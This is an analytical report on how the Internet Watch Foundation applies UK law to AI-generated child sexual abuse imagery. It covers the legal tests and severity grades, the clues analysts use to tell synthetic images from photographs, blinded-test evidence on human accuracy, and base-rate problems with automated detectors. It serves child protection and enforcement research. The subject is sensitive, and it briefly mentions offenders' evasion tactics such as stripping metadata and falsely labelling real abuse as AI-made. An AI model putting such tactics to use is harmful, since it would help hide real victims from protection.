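# How the Internet Watch Foundation identifies and grades AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

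## The legal tests and severity grades that analysts apply

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British not-for-profit organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and seeks its removal. Technology companies, government, international funders and the public fund it. Members of the public and partner organisations send it links, and its analysts also search for imagery themselves. They cover the parts of the internet that anyone can reach, including the dark web (sites that open only with special software), and leave encrypted chats, file-sharing networks and most material behind a paywall to the police. Possessing such imagery is a crime for almost everyone, so the IWF relies on legal permission to view, assess and retain it, which it mentions in *Harm without limits* (2026).

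The IWF received its first reports of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2023. It uses the term "AI CSAM" for images and videos of child sexual abuse that someone has made or edited with generative AI. Photographic abuse imagery is recorded by a camera and not edited with AI. In the IWF's casework, a "report" is generally one webpage, which may hold many images. An image is "actionable" if an analyst judges it criminal under UK law, because only then can the IWF seek its removal.

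UK law has no separate category for AI images. The IWF explained in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) that its analysts place each criminal image under one of two older statutes. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs (images that look like photographs) of children. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* covers "prohibited images", such as drawings and cartoons.

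### Does it show a child?

Under both Acts a child is a person under 18. A generated figure has no actual age, so the law relies on how the figure looks. Section 7 of the 1978 Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the impression it conveys. If the "predominant impression" is of a child, the image counts as one of a child even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. The 2009 Act has a nearly identical rule for prohibited images, and it expressly includes images of an imaginary child.

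If the case went to trial, the jury would decide the figure's age as a question of fact. Expert witnesses could not help them, because the courts regard this as something ordinary people can judge for themselves (*R v Land*, 1998, which the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, still relies on). The analyst therefore makes much the same judgment as a juror, but the IWF is cautious. When analysts cannot tell whether a figure is an older teenager or an adult, they mark the image "Age in Question" and take no action. Some of those images might well satisfy a jury, so the IWF probably undercounts criminal images of older teenagers.

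### Does it appear to be a photograph?

The choice of statute depends mostly on whether the image looks like a photograph. Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made "by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". Parliament added pseudo-photographs to the law in the mid-1990s, long before people had image generators at home, but the definition still works because "otherwise howsoever" covers any method of making an image.

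The test is whether the finished image looks like a photograph, whatever it was made from. Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, a law firm's note on *Goodland v DPP*, describes a man whom Bristol magistrates convicted over two photographs he had taped together. The appeal court held that the joined object did not appear to be a photograph, even though both parts were. The Crown Prosecution Service now advises prosecutors to prosecute an image as a photograph or pseudo-photograph if it would look like a photograph when printed, and its guidance lists AI-generated images among those that can meet this test.

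Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove how an image was made. The offence is the same whether it came from a camera or a computer, so showing that it was computer-generated does not help a defendant. IWF analysts do tag images as AI-generated, which helps the police and the specialists who try to identify victims, but an image's origin does not affect whether it is criminal.

The IWF's short accounts of the law leave out one exception. Parliament later widened the word "photograph" to include a tracing or other image "derived from the whole or part of a photograph or pseudo-photograph", even if the result looks nothing like a photograph. The Crown Prosecution Service warns its lawyers not to charge such derivatives as prohibited images by mistake. Two drawings that look alike can thus fall under different Acts if one was traced from a photograph and the other was invented. It is unclear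 how far this definition covers AI-generated images. An edited version of a particular photograph seems to fit it easily. It is much harder to say whether an image is "derived from" the photographs used to train a model, and the prosecutors' guidance does not address this. An analyst who has no source photograph for comparison can presumably judge only by appearance.

### Is it indecent, and how severe is it?

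An image that looks like a photograph of a child is criminal only if it is also indecent. The Acts do not define "indecent", and the courts ask for an objective judgement rather than a personal reaction. That judgement takes account of the child's age, but not the circumstances in which someone took the picture or their motives. Judges excluded circumstances and motives in cases about photographers, but the rule suits generated imagery well because an analyst seldom knows anything about the maker.

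Many images of children on abuse forums fall below this line. The IWF expected police to put most of the images it rejected in 2023 into their "category 6", which covers indicative, borderline or notable material. Such images may interest investigators even though the IWF has no power to act on them.

An indecent image then gets one of three grades. They come from the Sentencing Council, the body that writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, and the IWF applies them as follows:

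- Category A is for "penetrative sexual activity". Sadism belongs here too, as does any sexual activity with an animal.
- Category B is for sexual activity without penetration.
- Category C is for "other indecent images", meaning those that fit neither of the grades above.

Category C covers any image that meets the indecency test but doesn't belong in Categories A or B, so its contents are varied. None of the definitions refers to realism or origin, so an AI-generated pseudo-photograph gets the same grade as a photograph with the same content.

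The grade affects how a defendant is charged and sentenced. Prosecutors normally group the images into at most three counts for each type of offence, one per category, and the sentencing guideline sets the starting point for the sentence by category. The number of images matters less than it once did; a high volume is now one of 18 aggravating factors.

### Which law covers possession

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers possession only where the person holds the image "with a view to" distributing or showing it, or to someone else doing so. The IWF has therefore been slightly wrong to describe the Act as criminalising the "taking, distribution and possession" of these images. Possession without such a purpose is an offence under section 160 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*. That section has covered pseudo-photographs since February 1995 and uses the definitions in section 7 of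 the 1978 Act, so analysts ask the same questions under either Act. The maximum sentences differ, as the government's *Guidance for young people* sets out.

| Conduct | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking, making, distributing or showing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or possessing one with a view to distributing or showing it | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 | 10 years |
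| Simple possession of an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | 5 years |
| Possession of a prohibited image of a child | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | 3 years |

The five-year offence is becoming rare in practice. The courts have interpreted "making" broadly enough to include downloading an image or opening an email attachment that contains one, and the Crown Prosecution Service generally prefers that charge. A person who only viewed images on a screen can therefore face the ten-year maximum.

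### If it does not look like a photograph

If the image is plainly a cartoon, or a rendering that nobody would take for a photograph, the analyst applies section 62 of the 2009 Act. Indecency alone is not enough under this section, and an image is prohibited only if it meets all three requirements.

The image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced "solely or principally for ...". If the image belongs to a series, the series counts as context. An image that would be pornographic on its own may not be pornographic as part of a longer narrative.

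The image must also either focus solely or principally on a child's genitals or anal region, or portray one of six sexual acts listed in the section. These cover intercourse or oral sex, masturbation and penetration, including cases where the child is present without taking part, and intercourse or oral sex with an animal.

Finally, the image must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". Prosecutors treat this as one concept rather than three alternatives, with "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of "obscene" in its ordinary dictionary sense.

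Section 65 excludes any indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph, so an image cannot be in both classes. Images in a film with a classification certificate are also generally exempt, unless somebody has extracted them for sexual arousal.

Which Act applies can therefore determine whether an image is illegal at all, as well as the length of the sentence. A realistic image in Category C needs only to be indecent, but an unrealistic image with the same content may fail the closed list or the obscenity requirement and so be lawful to possess. Near the top of the scale, the judgement about realism usually decides only which crime has been committed. Section 62 extends to England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not to Scotland. The IWF's 2026 statement that AI-generated abuse imagery is illegal in the UK "regardless of its photorealism" is a fair summary for most of the country, but it is less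 precise than the statutes.

The IWF does not sort prohibited images by severity, age or sex. The only reason it gives is "the limitations of IWF's remit". It may also be that severity is not graded because Categories A to C belong to the sentencing guideline for indecent photographs, and section 62 has no severity scale of its own. That does not explain the omission of age and sex, which an analyst could in principle record for a drawn figure. Every IWF breakdown by category or age therefore covers only the realistic images.

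### What happens to the image next

The classification determines which of the IWF's lists the image joins. Realistic images go onto the URL List, which internet companies use to block webpages, and onto the Hash List, which contains digital fingerprints of files (hashes) that companies use to find and block further copies. Non-photographic images go onto a separate list. The IWF has searched mainly for photographs and pseudo-photographs, so analysts come across fewer prohibited images than they otherwise might.

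Removal depends on where the website is. The IWF pursues sites abroad, but countries take different views of non-photographic and computer-generated imagery. In 2023, the IWF expected AI-generated images to be slower and more complicated to remove than photographs.

### Where the analysts found it hard

The analysts who had to answer these questions in October 2023 found them less tidy than they look when set out in order. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours on 11,108 images for the first snapshot study, the IWF's assessment of AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum over about a month. They spent an average of about 28 seconds on each image, but the time must have varied widely, as most of the images were not criminal and some of the others took much longer.

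Realism was the most awkward point. One analyst found it "odd to question the realness of something that you know isn't real", and added that it made the difference between the two laws clearer. Analysts know that the image is synthetic, but must judge how it would strike somebody who did not know. Another said that hashing this material was harder than usual because so many questions were open at once: "Is it a child? Is it actionable? Is it photorealistic?" The same analyst wondered about content that was not physically feasible, and reported that images with impossible anatomy took a lot longer to work out and grade. A third sought other opinions on the strangest ones.

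Asking a colleague is a sensible safeguard, but the judgement is still subjective. The IWF wrote that the outcome depends on "individual assessors' determinations" of whether an image appears to be a photograph. It published no figure for how often two analysts, looking at the same image separately, chose the same law or the same category, so it is hard to know how much the totals would have changed with different analysts.

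### Should there be one law?

In 2023, the IWF suggested that the arrival of AI imagery, and the difficulty of sorting it between laws and categories, might justify combining the legislation. It thought a merger would certainly "dissolve the difficulties" of assessment but would create new ones. It did not specify these beyond noting that other countries' laws would still differ, and it left any specific recommendation to a future review.

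The main new difficulty with a merger is that a single law needs a single threshold. If indecency were enough for every image, many drawings that are now lawful would become criminal. If every image had to be pornographic and obscene, some photographs now in Category C would no longer be covered, which nobody is proposing. In *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), the legal scholar Antoniou argued that the section 62 offence was already broad and should be narrowed instead. The IWF's reservation seems well founded, because analysts have a real problem only with borderline images, and a merger would change the law for all the others too.

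### What prosecutors, police and Parliament have done since

In 2023 the IWF said that judges' attitude to AI-generated pseudo-photographs was untested. It thought a court might pass a lighter sentence for such an image on the ground that no actual child had been harmed.

The Crown Prosecution Service has since answered the IWF's question about charging. As of January 2026, its guidance applied the law equally to photographs and pseudo-photographs "regardless as to their method of creation". The guidance neither suggests nor rules out lighter sentences for AI images, which leaves the IWF's question about sentencing to the courts.

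Police forces deal with differences between graders through the shared Child Abuse Image Database, which recognises files by their hashes. Once three forces have given an image the same grade, the database stores it as "trusted", and later investigators can rely on the grade without viewing the image again. This works very well for images that circulate for years. It helps much less with newly generated images, which match nothing in the database, so an officer has to view and describe each one. As of September 2023, the College of Policing's course for graders did not cover AI imagery, and the IWF asked for it to be added.

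Unlike IWF analysts, prosecutors can also leave a borderline image unresolved under the guidance if it is one of many. They work from police descriptions and hardly ever view the images. Courts may therefore settle few of the hard cases about realism, however many prosecutions there are.

Parliament has not changed the tests. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the wording of section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* was still the same in July. The new Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and defines the images using the existing definitions of pseudo-photograph and prohibited image. For Scotland, the definition covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. A new power to scan devices at the border uses the same definitions. Outside Scotland, the Act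 in effect groups both classes under one name for these purposes but keeps their separate tests.

The Act also closes a gap that the IWF had pointed out. The offence of possessing a manual on child sexual abuse did not cover guides for creating pseudo-photographs. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the amended offence will cover both pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, for consistency. Neither this change nor the image-generator offence was yet in force in August 2026.

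Section 107, also not in force by then, introduces a different test. It covers realistic pornographic images of sexual activity in which a participant is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The test is what a reasonable person would think after looking at the image and considering any accompanying sound or information, and one of the conditions is that the people shown are real. The pseudo-photograph test has no such condition, and IWF analysts still apply it to realistic AI-generated images.

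## How analysts decide whether an image is AI-generated

The tag that marks an image as AI-generated matters mainly to the police, because a photograph of abuse shows a real child who may still be in danger, while a wholly generated image may show no real person. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began recording AI-generated images in May 2023, according to its *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF sounds alarm*.

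In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, part of its annual report for 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) states that analysts recorded imagery as AI-generated "only if its source or metadata suggests this". Its March 2026 report has almost the same wording. The IWF does not define "source". Analysts count imagery without such evidence as photographic by default, and the IWF accepts that the true number of AI images may be higher than its figures.

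### Where the image was posted and what the poster said

Where an image appears is often the best clue. Some websites carry only AI images, and several long-standing abuse forums added AI sections during 2023. Much of the material in the snapshot studies came from sections like these, so analysts had good reason to think it was synthetic before viewing it.

This works less well where people mix AI images with photographs. The IWF's 2023 report described AI images in such mixtures as especially hard to detect, and by 2026 analysts often found the two side by side. Knowing that a webpage contains some AI images does little to help analysts decide whether any particular image on it is AI-generated.

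Posters' own statements are harder to rely on. Many say their images are AI-generated, and the IWF could not tell why. They might want to discourage the police or the site's owner from acting, or they might just be giving information. Somebody posting photographs of real abuse would also want to discourage the police, so a disclaimer is least reliable when the abuse is real, which is when a mistake would do the most harm.

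The IWF usually cannot check such claims. In 2023 it found an account advertising custom AI images, but the content was hidden and analysts could not confirm what was for sale. In January 2026 a forum user shared 16 images, three of them in Category C, and named the commercial image generator that had supposedly produced them, a claim the IWF called "unverifiable".

### Metadata

Metadata, the information stored with a file, can record the software that made an image. It is the most specific evidence an analyst is likely to get, but most files do not have it. *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) has the best figures. For that report, the Internet Watch Foundation returned to the forum it had examined in its first snapshot study.

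Analysts identified 13,906 AI-generated images posted there between 9 March and 7 April 2024, or 12,148 after removing duplicates. With help from Camera Forensics, an image-forensics company, the IWF then extracted the files' remaining metadata. Only 1,675 images (14%) had useful metadata.

Some of those files recorded the instructions that the user had typed, the models involved and later editing. In some cases this was enough to reproduce the image almost perfectly, which is very strong proof of its origin. The main model was identifiable in 1,290 files, and the IWF estimated that up to 30% of these images may have come from models trained further on abuse imagery.

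The other 10,473 images had no useful metadata, although the IWF had identified all of them as AI-generated. The IWF attributed the missing metadata to posters routinely removing it. A file without metadata could therefore be either synthetic or photographic, and an analyst who relied on metadata alone would have missed 86% of this collection.

Even the 14% may not apply elsewhere. The IWF warned that the images with metadata probably came from the same few sets and the same few posters, so how careful one person was could have changed the figure a lot. The study also started with images already identified as AI-generated, so it cannot show how often metadata would expose a synthetic image that an analyst found among photographs.

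Metadata is not conclusive even when it is present. In 2023 the IWF pointed out that people can add AI-identifying metadata to a real photograph as well as remove it from a generated image. The industry was then developing standards for labelling AI images but had not yet agreed on a common one. A detailed record of how an image was generated is still much better evidence than a label alone, because an investigator can check the record against the picture.

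### Visible errors

Visible errors used to be the easiest evidence that an image was AI-generated. When analysts saw their first AI images in spring 2023, the backgrounds did not line up and bodies were often plainly wrong. By October, the IWF was reporting that even highly trained analysts had real difficulty with some images.

The analysts disagreed about how realistic AI images had become. One thought they were still "quite simple to spot". Another knew the common faults and was looking at images already labelled as AI-generated, yet would have struggled to tell some of them from photographs. Images of one person tended to be more convincing than images of several people.

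Video was about two years behind still images. In the first half of 2024, fully synthetic videos flickered and moved jerkily, and the IWF thought they were obviously not real. But the best videos made by altering existing footage were already almost seamless.

Analysts then lost a more general clue, the overly polished look they had often mentioned when people asked how they recognised AI images. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, part of its annual report for 2025, they said this no longer applied. Many AI images still looked glossy, but others were grainy and badly lit, like many of the photographs analysts see every day.

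By March 2026, the only irregularity analysts still found was minor blurring, which untrained people would have trouble seeing. Complex videos with several people still had other faults, mostly in the background and in secondary figures.

Analysts can look for typical AI faults only in images they already believe to be AI-generated, so this finding presumably describes images identified through other evidence. If anything, that makes it more worrying, because unidentified AI images are unlikely to stand out if the known ones look almost flawless.

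A visible fault still suggests that the picture is not an untouched photograph, although ordinary editing software can leave faults too. The absence of faults is no longer evidence either way.

### Recognising a victim

Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes in her foreword to the 2026 report that the victim is often the only clue that some imagery is AI-generated, because analysts are familiar with the child and can tell that the scene never took place.

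Analysts see images of the same children again and again, so they may well notice one that does not belong. For example, one girl, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was rescued after her abuser had recorded her abuse. Five years after her rescue, IWF staff saw her image at least 347 times in three months, or about five times each working day. People have since trained AI models to generate new images of her.

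This method does not help when the child is invented, or is a real child the analyst has never seen. It also depends on knowing what happened to the child, which analysts know mainly from images that have already circulated. An unfamiliar picture of a known victim could be synthetic, or it could be a real photograph that the abuser had kept private. An impossible setting or the wrong apparent age might show that the picture is synthetic, but if it shows an ordinary room, the analyst might not be able to tell. The IWF gives no figures for how often analysts identify images this way or how often they are right.

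### What a child says about their own image

The child shown in an image may know best whether it is real. Under-18s in the UK can report nude or sexual imagery of themselves through Report Remove, a confidential service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they believe the imagery is fake.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 420 reports in the first six months of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, and analysts actioned 268 of them. In all of 2025, it received 397 such reports, and analysts actioned 221. These figures are easy to overinterpret.

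The CADE Project, a civil society initiative on digital policy, points out in *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* that "faked" is the child's description and covers computer graphics and ordinary image editing as well as AI. Analysts who action a report have judged only that it contains criminal imagery, not how that imagery was made. A report can also contain several images, so the criminal image may not be the one the child called fake.

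The IWF's announcement was inconsistent about who had judged the imagery to be faked. It first said that analysts had "confirmed" more AI or otherwise manipulated imagery than in all of 2025, but later said that the actioned reports contained faked imagery "according to the reporter". The second description is accurate. Because the 268 reports rely on the reporter's judgment that the imagery was faked, they should not be added to the IWF's counts of AI-generated images.

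Children usually know better than any analyst whether they ever posed for a picture like the one they are reporting, so their statements are still generally reliable on that point. A child who was filmed secretly could mistake a real image for a fake, but that is probably uncommon. Children often cannot know which kind of software somebody used.

### Do the IWF's accounts agree?

The written rule mentions only source and metadata, while Smith's foreword stresses recognition. *'Infinite violations'*, a Euronews article by Desmarais (2026), gives a third account, in which the IWF labels content as AI-generated if it has obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if the original creator gave any information about how they used AI. This list omits metadata, unless it counts as information from the creator.

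These accounts may both be true if analysts don't record everything they notice. An analyst might be sure that an image is synthetic but leave it untagged because there is no evidence about its source. Applied strictly, this rule would require an analyst who recognised Olivia in a scene that never happened to record the image as photographic whenever the poster had said nothing and the file had no metadata. It seems unlikely that analysts work this way, since the tags are partly meant to help identify victims.

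A broader reading of "source", as anyone who supplies information about the image, works better. It covers both the creator's statements and the victim's claims. Recognition of a victim fits less well, although that knowledge also comes from outside the picture. Obvious mistakes don't fit because they are in the picture itself.

The 2026 report also describes at least two Report Remove cases that do not fit the rule as written. The young people left no comments, but the IWF still described the clips as AI-generated, apparently because of what analysts could see in them. The IWF does not say whether it counted these clips in its AI statistics.

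The rule is most likely a simplified description of a looser practice. Analysts probably use whatever evidence they have, with source and metadata settling most cases because other kinds are seldom available. That would make all three accounts roughly true, though Euronews's first criterion would still contradict the word "only". The IWF could resolve this by publishing what counts as a source and whether a visible error is ever enough to classify an image as AI-generated. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how many images that analysts recognise as AI-generated are missing from its totals.

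### When analysts get it wrong

Analysts can mistake an AI image for a photograph. In 2023 the IWF thought it "not impossible" that they had already done so, and in its annual report for 2024 it called such mistakes "increasingly likely". The mistakes make little difference to removal, since the IWF blocks realistic AI images and photographs through the same lists. They mainly affect the police, who may spend time looking for a child who does not exist, which delays help for real children.

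The IWF believes that it rarely causes this itself. Its analysts refer a child to the police only when they have identifying information, such as a name, school or region, which they would not expect to find for an AI-generated child. The argument is sound for invented children, but the police also receive images from other sources, such as a suspect's computer, that no IWF analyst has filtered.

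The opposite mistake, accepting a real photograph as AI-generated, is worse because the police may give the case a lower priority or stop looking for a real child. By October 2023, law enforcement had identified the first case of a perpetrator claiming that real images were AI-generated. A check against the Child Abuse Image Database showed where the images had come from.

That result was reassuring, but the check worked only because the database already had a record of the images. It would find no match for a photograph of recent abuse that nobody has reported yet, so it is least useful when the child is most likely to still be in danger.

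The IWF treats an image as photographic when there is no evidence of AI. This makes sense because overlooking a real child is worse than making a wasted search, although the rule undercounts AI images. Its weakness is that if a poster's claim that an image is AI-generated counts as evidence from the source, the poster can supply that evidence by lying. The IWF does not explain whether analysts look for anything to support such a claim before they tag an image.

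Defendants can also claim in court that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated, which the IWF's 2026 report described as a "deepfake defence". The IWF thought such arguments were still limited, and was chiefly concerned about countries that treat AI imagery more leniently. In Britain, the defence could matter if prosecutors were using an image to prove that the defendant had abused the child, rather than only that the defendant possessed the image.

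Some images are both photographic and synthetic. Analysts have seen forum users discuss using AI to alter real abuse imagery so that nobody can recognise the people in it. Tagging such an image as AI would be correct, but the real child in it would still need to be found.

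## Whether the best AI imagery can be told from photographs

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation described the most convincing AI-generated abuse imagery as "visually indistinguishable" from photographic abuse imagery, even for trained analysts. By March 2026 its chief executive, Kerry Smith, was calling the AI imagery that analysts encounter "often indistinguishable" from photographs. "Indistinguishable" can mean at least three things here, and there is much stronger evidence for some than for others.

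The claim that an AI image cannot be told from a photograph can mean only that the image looks enough like a photograph to meet the legal test. It can also mean that a trained analyst cannot tell from the picture alone whether it came from a camera, or that nothing can settle the question, not even software, metadata or knowledge of the child.

An image can meet the legal test of appearing to be a photograph even when viewers can tell that it isn't one. An analyst in the Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 report described AI images with "highly unrealistic settings" that still "look real". Such an image may well meet the test, although the analyst knows at once that nobody could have photographed the scene.

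### What the IWF has claimed

In its 2023 report, the IWF said that most of the AI imagery found was realistic enough to be treated like photographs, which is a claim about the legal test. In the next sentence, it said that the most convincing images were visually indistinguishable from photographs, even for analysts. The IWF never said that most AI images could fool its staff, though a hurried reader could easily combine the two sentences that way.

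The Internet Watch Foundation's annual report for 2024 says that the most convincing AI imagery "can be" visually indistinguishable from photographs. This is a fairly modest claim, since it would be true of a collection in which ten images fooled analysts and ten thousand did not.

The IWF later moved from saying that indistinguishable images existed to saying that they were common. In its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, part of the annual report for 2025, an analyst wrote that "in many cases" the images look indistinguishable from photographic material. Smith used the word "often" in March 2026. The change is believable because many visible faults had disappeared by then, but the IWF has published no count to support either "many" or "often". Its best-known realism figure, the 90% from the 2024 snapshot study, measures only the share of images that met the legal test.

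The IWF has also confused the legal test with the ability to fool an analyst. On its page of image data for 2025, it states that UK law treats AI images like photographs when they "cannot be distinguished from real photographs". The statute requires only that an image appear to be a photograph, which is easier to meet. Anyone who took the IWF's wording literally would conclude that all 4,586 realistic AI images it recorded that year were indistinguishable from photographs, which the figures do not show.

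None of these statements supports the claim that no method can tell the best AI imagery from photographs. The word "visually" limits the 2023 claim to what people can see. Smith also writes in the foreword that analysts recognise some victims, which is itself a method.

### How much the analysts' testimony is worth

The evidence that AI images can fool analysts comes mostly from the analysts' own statements. The Internet Watch Foundation published comments on realism from four analysts who graded images for its first snapshot study.

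One analyst called some images "near flawless" and would have struggled to tell them from photographs, even knowing that they were AI-generated. Another found AI images "quite simple to spot", pointing to faults such as extra fingers and odd lighting, but expected them to confuse the public. A third was surprised by how lifelike they were. The fourth found some "scarily realistic" and worried that future images would be so good that "we won't even notice".

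The analysts who made the first two comments could both have been right about the same collection, because one was describing the hardest images and the other was describing typical ones.

The comment from the analyst who expected to struggle is the more convincing of the two. People who already know an answer tend to overestimate how easily they would have worked it out, so the analyst who found the images simple to spot might have done much worse without being told what they were. The analyst who expected to struggle was probably subject to the same bias and still expected the task to be hard.

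The IWF had a reason to emphasise realism, because it published the report, with recommendations for ministers, shortly before the government's AI summit. It did not explain how it chose the comments it printed, but they included the view that AI images were easy to spot, which somewhat reduces the worry that it selected only alarming ones.

The testimony is good evidence that analysts found some AI images very hard to tell from photographs by October 2023, and that the problem has since grown. It cannot show how often analysts misjudge an image.

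### Why the studies cannot give an error rate

The snapshot studies could not measure how often analysts mistake AI images for photographs, or photographs for AI images, because every image in them was AI-generated and the analysts knew it.

In ordinary casework, by contrast, any mistakes analysts make usually go uncounted, because nobody learns afterwards where the image came from.

A blinded test would solve both problems. The organisers would mix AI images and photographs, all of known origin, and match them for content, severity and picture quality. Analysts would judge each file separately, without its metadata or any information about where it had appeared. The organisers would report how many AI images the analysts took for photographs separately from how many photographs they took for AI, because the second mistake is more dangerous and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish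 between the two.

Finding suitable photographs would be difficult. Pictures taken before image generators became available are not AI-generated, but analysts might recognise them or be able to tell that they came from older cameras. Photographs from recent police investigations would be better if the analysts had not seen them before. The test should also include AI images of both known victims and invented children, because recognising a victim is a different skill from recognising a synthetic picture.

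A test like this would expose analysts to more distressing material, which is a serious objection. The IWF could reduce the harm by using images that analysts have to grade anyway. Some files in the 2024 snapshot study still had useful metadata. If a similar collection were mixed with photographs, analysts could record their opinion of each image before seeing its metadata.

The IWF cites no blinded test for any of its statements about realism. It is one of the few organisations that could run one, because it has legal permission to view and retain this imagery.

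### What experiments with lawful images have found

Blinded tests on ordinary pictures have produced very different results. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used the kind of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. They collected 200 real photographs and made 1,200 AI counterparts with six image generators. Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 images, half of them real.

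The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 34.6% of the AI images for photographs and 35.8% of the photographs for AI images. But they detected 93% of the images from the easiest generator and only 48.5% from the hardest, which is no better than guessing, so the overall figure depended heavily on which generators the researchers chose.

The choice of images matters just as much. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on a set of 120 images chosen for their difficulty. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reported mean accuracy of about 85% and a median of 90% among 1,664 people who each judged 20 portraits.

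The 85% score on portraits is a little less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the 210 portraits in the pool were AI-generated. A participant who saw that mix and called every portrait AI would have scored about 67%. Still, 85% is far above what guessing could achieve, so some newer AI images are evidently not hard to recognise.

Some people also do much better than the average. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of the participants who saw at least ten images judged at least nine of the first ten correctly. Only about 1% would have managed that by guessing. Participants began by calling 63% of images fake, which shows why researchers need to count photographs wrongly called fake as well as AI images missed. A very suspicious person catches more AI images but also rejects more photographs.

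### What carries over to IWF analysts

The generator very probably affects analysts' accuracy too. If the same people can detect nearly all the images from one generator but only half of those from another, any error rate for analysts would apply only to a particular mix of images at a particular time. An analyst who did well in 2023 might do badly now, even with the same skill.

Practice alone may not help much. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, accuracy was 63.2% on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five, a difference that could be chance. Pavão also found only limited improvement when people repeated the test. However, neither result is strong evidence about training, and judging twenty images is hardly comparable to years of daily work. Tan and colleagues recommend trained human review for courts, but they deliberately tested people without such training.

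Analysts also have the advantage of knowing what photographic abuse imagery usually looks like, recognising many victims, and being able to ask a colleague. The participants in the legal-evidence experiment could not zoom in. More time might help analysts less than expected, because those participants were right 72% of the time when they answered fastest and 60.6% when they answered slowest. Tan and colleagues think people spend longest on the images they cannot classify.

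The accuracy figures themselves do not apply to abuse imagery, because people's mistakes varied with the subject, even among pictures of ordinary objects. Participants rejected 51.3% of the real receipts but only 27.5% of the real product defects. Abuse imagery differs from both receipts and portraits.

Participants in these experiments also knew they were looking for AI images. An IWF analyst doing ordinary casework is mainly deciding whether an image is criminal, and nearly all the images are photographs. Rare things are easier to miss when nobody is looking for them, so analysts could do worse in casework than in a test with the same images.

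### What automatic detectors can add

A detector, or classifier, scores how likely each image is to be AI-generated, and the user chooses the score at which the software flags an image. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) noted that Thorn, an American child-protection charity, had released a detector and claimed high accuracy. The IWF doubted that any detector could be 100% effective, but thought an imperfect one could help police find the cases most likely to involve a child in need of protection.

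High accuracy means little by itself. If 1% of a collection is AI-generated, software that labels every image a photograph is 99% accurate but detects none of the AI-generated images.

Tan and colleagues gave their 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models that can interpret pictures. None of the models classified a real photograph as AI-generated, but the weakest detected only 32% of the AI images and the best 58%. On images from the generator that was hardest to detect, the four models averaged 5.9%. Newer versions of the models are now available and may do better, but the generators are improving too.

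Software built for detection also has difficulty with new generators. Tan and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Epstein and colleagues trained detectors on generators as they appeared. This improved detection of later generators, but accuracy still fell when a new generator had a substantially different design. Tan and colleagues used images that were almost unaltered after generation, so their results may not apply to files that people have repeatedly copied and compressed.

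Some of the hardest AI images can be detected, since one tool found 5.9% of them without flagging any photographs. But if an image has no metadata and no recognisable victim, there may currently be no reliable way to tell whether it is AI-generated.

### Why most flags could be wrong

An image that a detector scores at 0.9 may have much less than a 90% chance of being AI-generated if AI images are rare in the collection. Suppose a developer tests the detector on equal numbers of AI images and photographs, and nine out of ten images with that score are AI-generated. An AI image is then nine times as likely as a photograph to receive the score. In a collection with 99 photographs for every AI image, the same score would mean a chance of only about 8%, because far more photographs could receive it by mistake.

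In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse, and its analysts identified 4,586 of them, about 1%, as AI-generated, according to its image data.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 such images are AI-generated and the other 99,000 are photographs. At a hypothetical detection rate of 90%, a detector would flag 900 of the AI images. The number of wrong flags would depend on how often it mistakes a photograph for AI.

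| Photographs wrongly flagged | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 10% |

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 5% of photographs as AI-generated, about 85% of its flags would be wrong, and each of those would be on a photograph of a real child.

The perfect record of the four AI models does not remove this problem, because the experiment had only 200 real photographs. A model that wrongly flagged 1.5% of photographs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of correctly classifying all 200. The same model would wrongly flag 1,485 of the 99,000 photographs, more than the total number of AI images in the collection.

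The 1% share is uncertain too, because analysts probably miss some AI images. If the true share were 3%, about 64% of the flags in the first row would be wrong. The share is higher for videos, at about 5% (3,443 of the 63,682 criminal videos assessed in 2025), according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Roughly half of the flags on videos would be wrong at the error rates in the first row.

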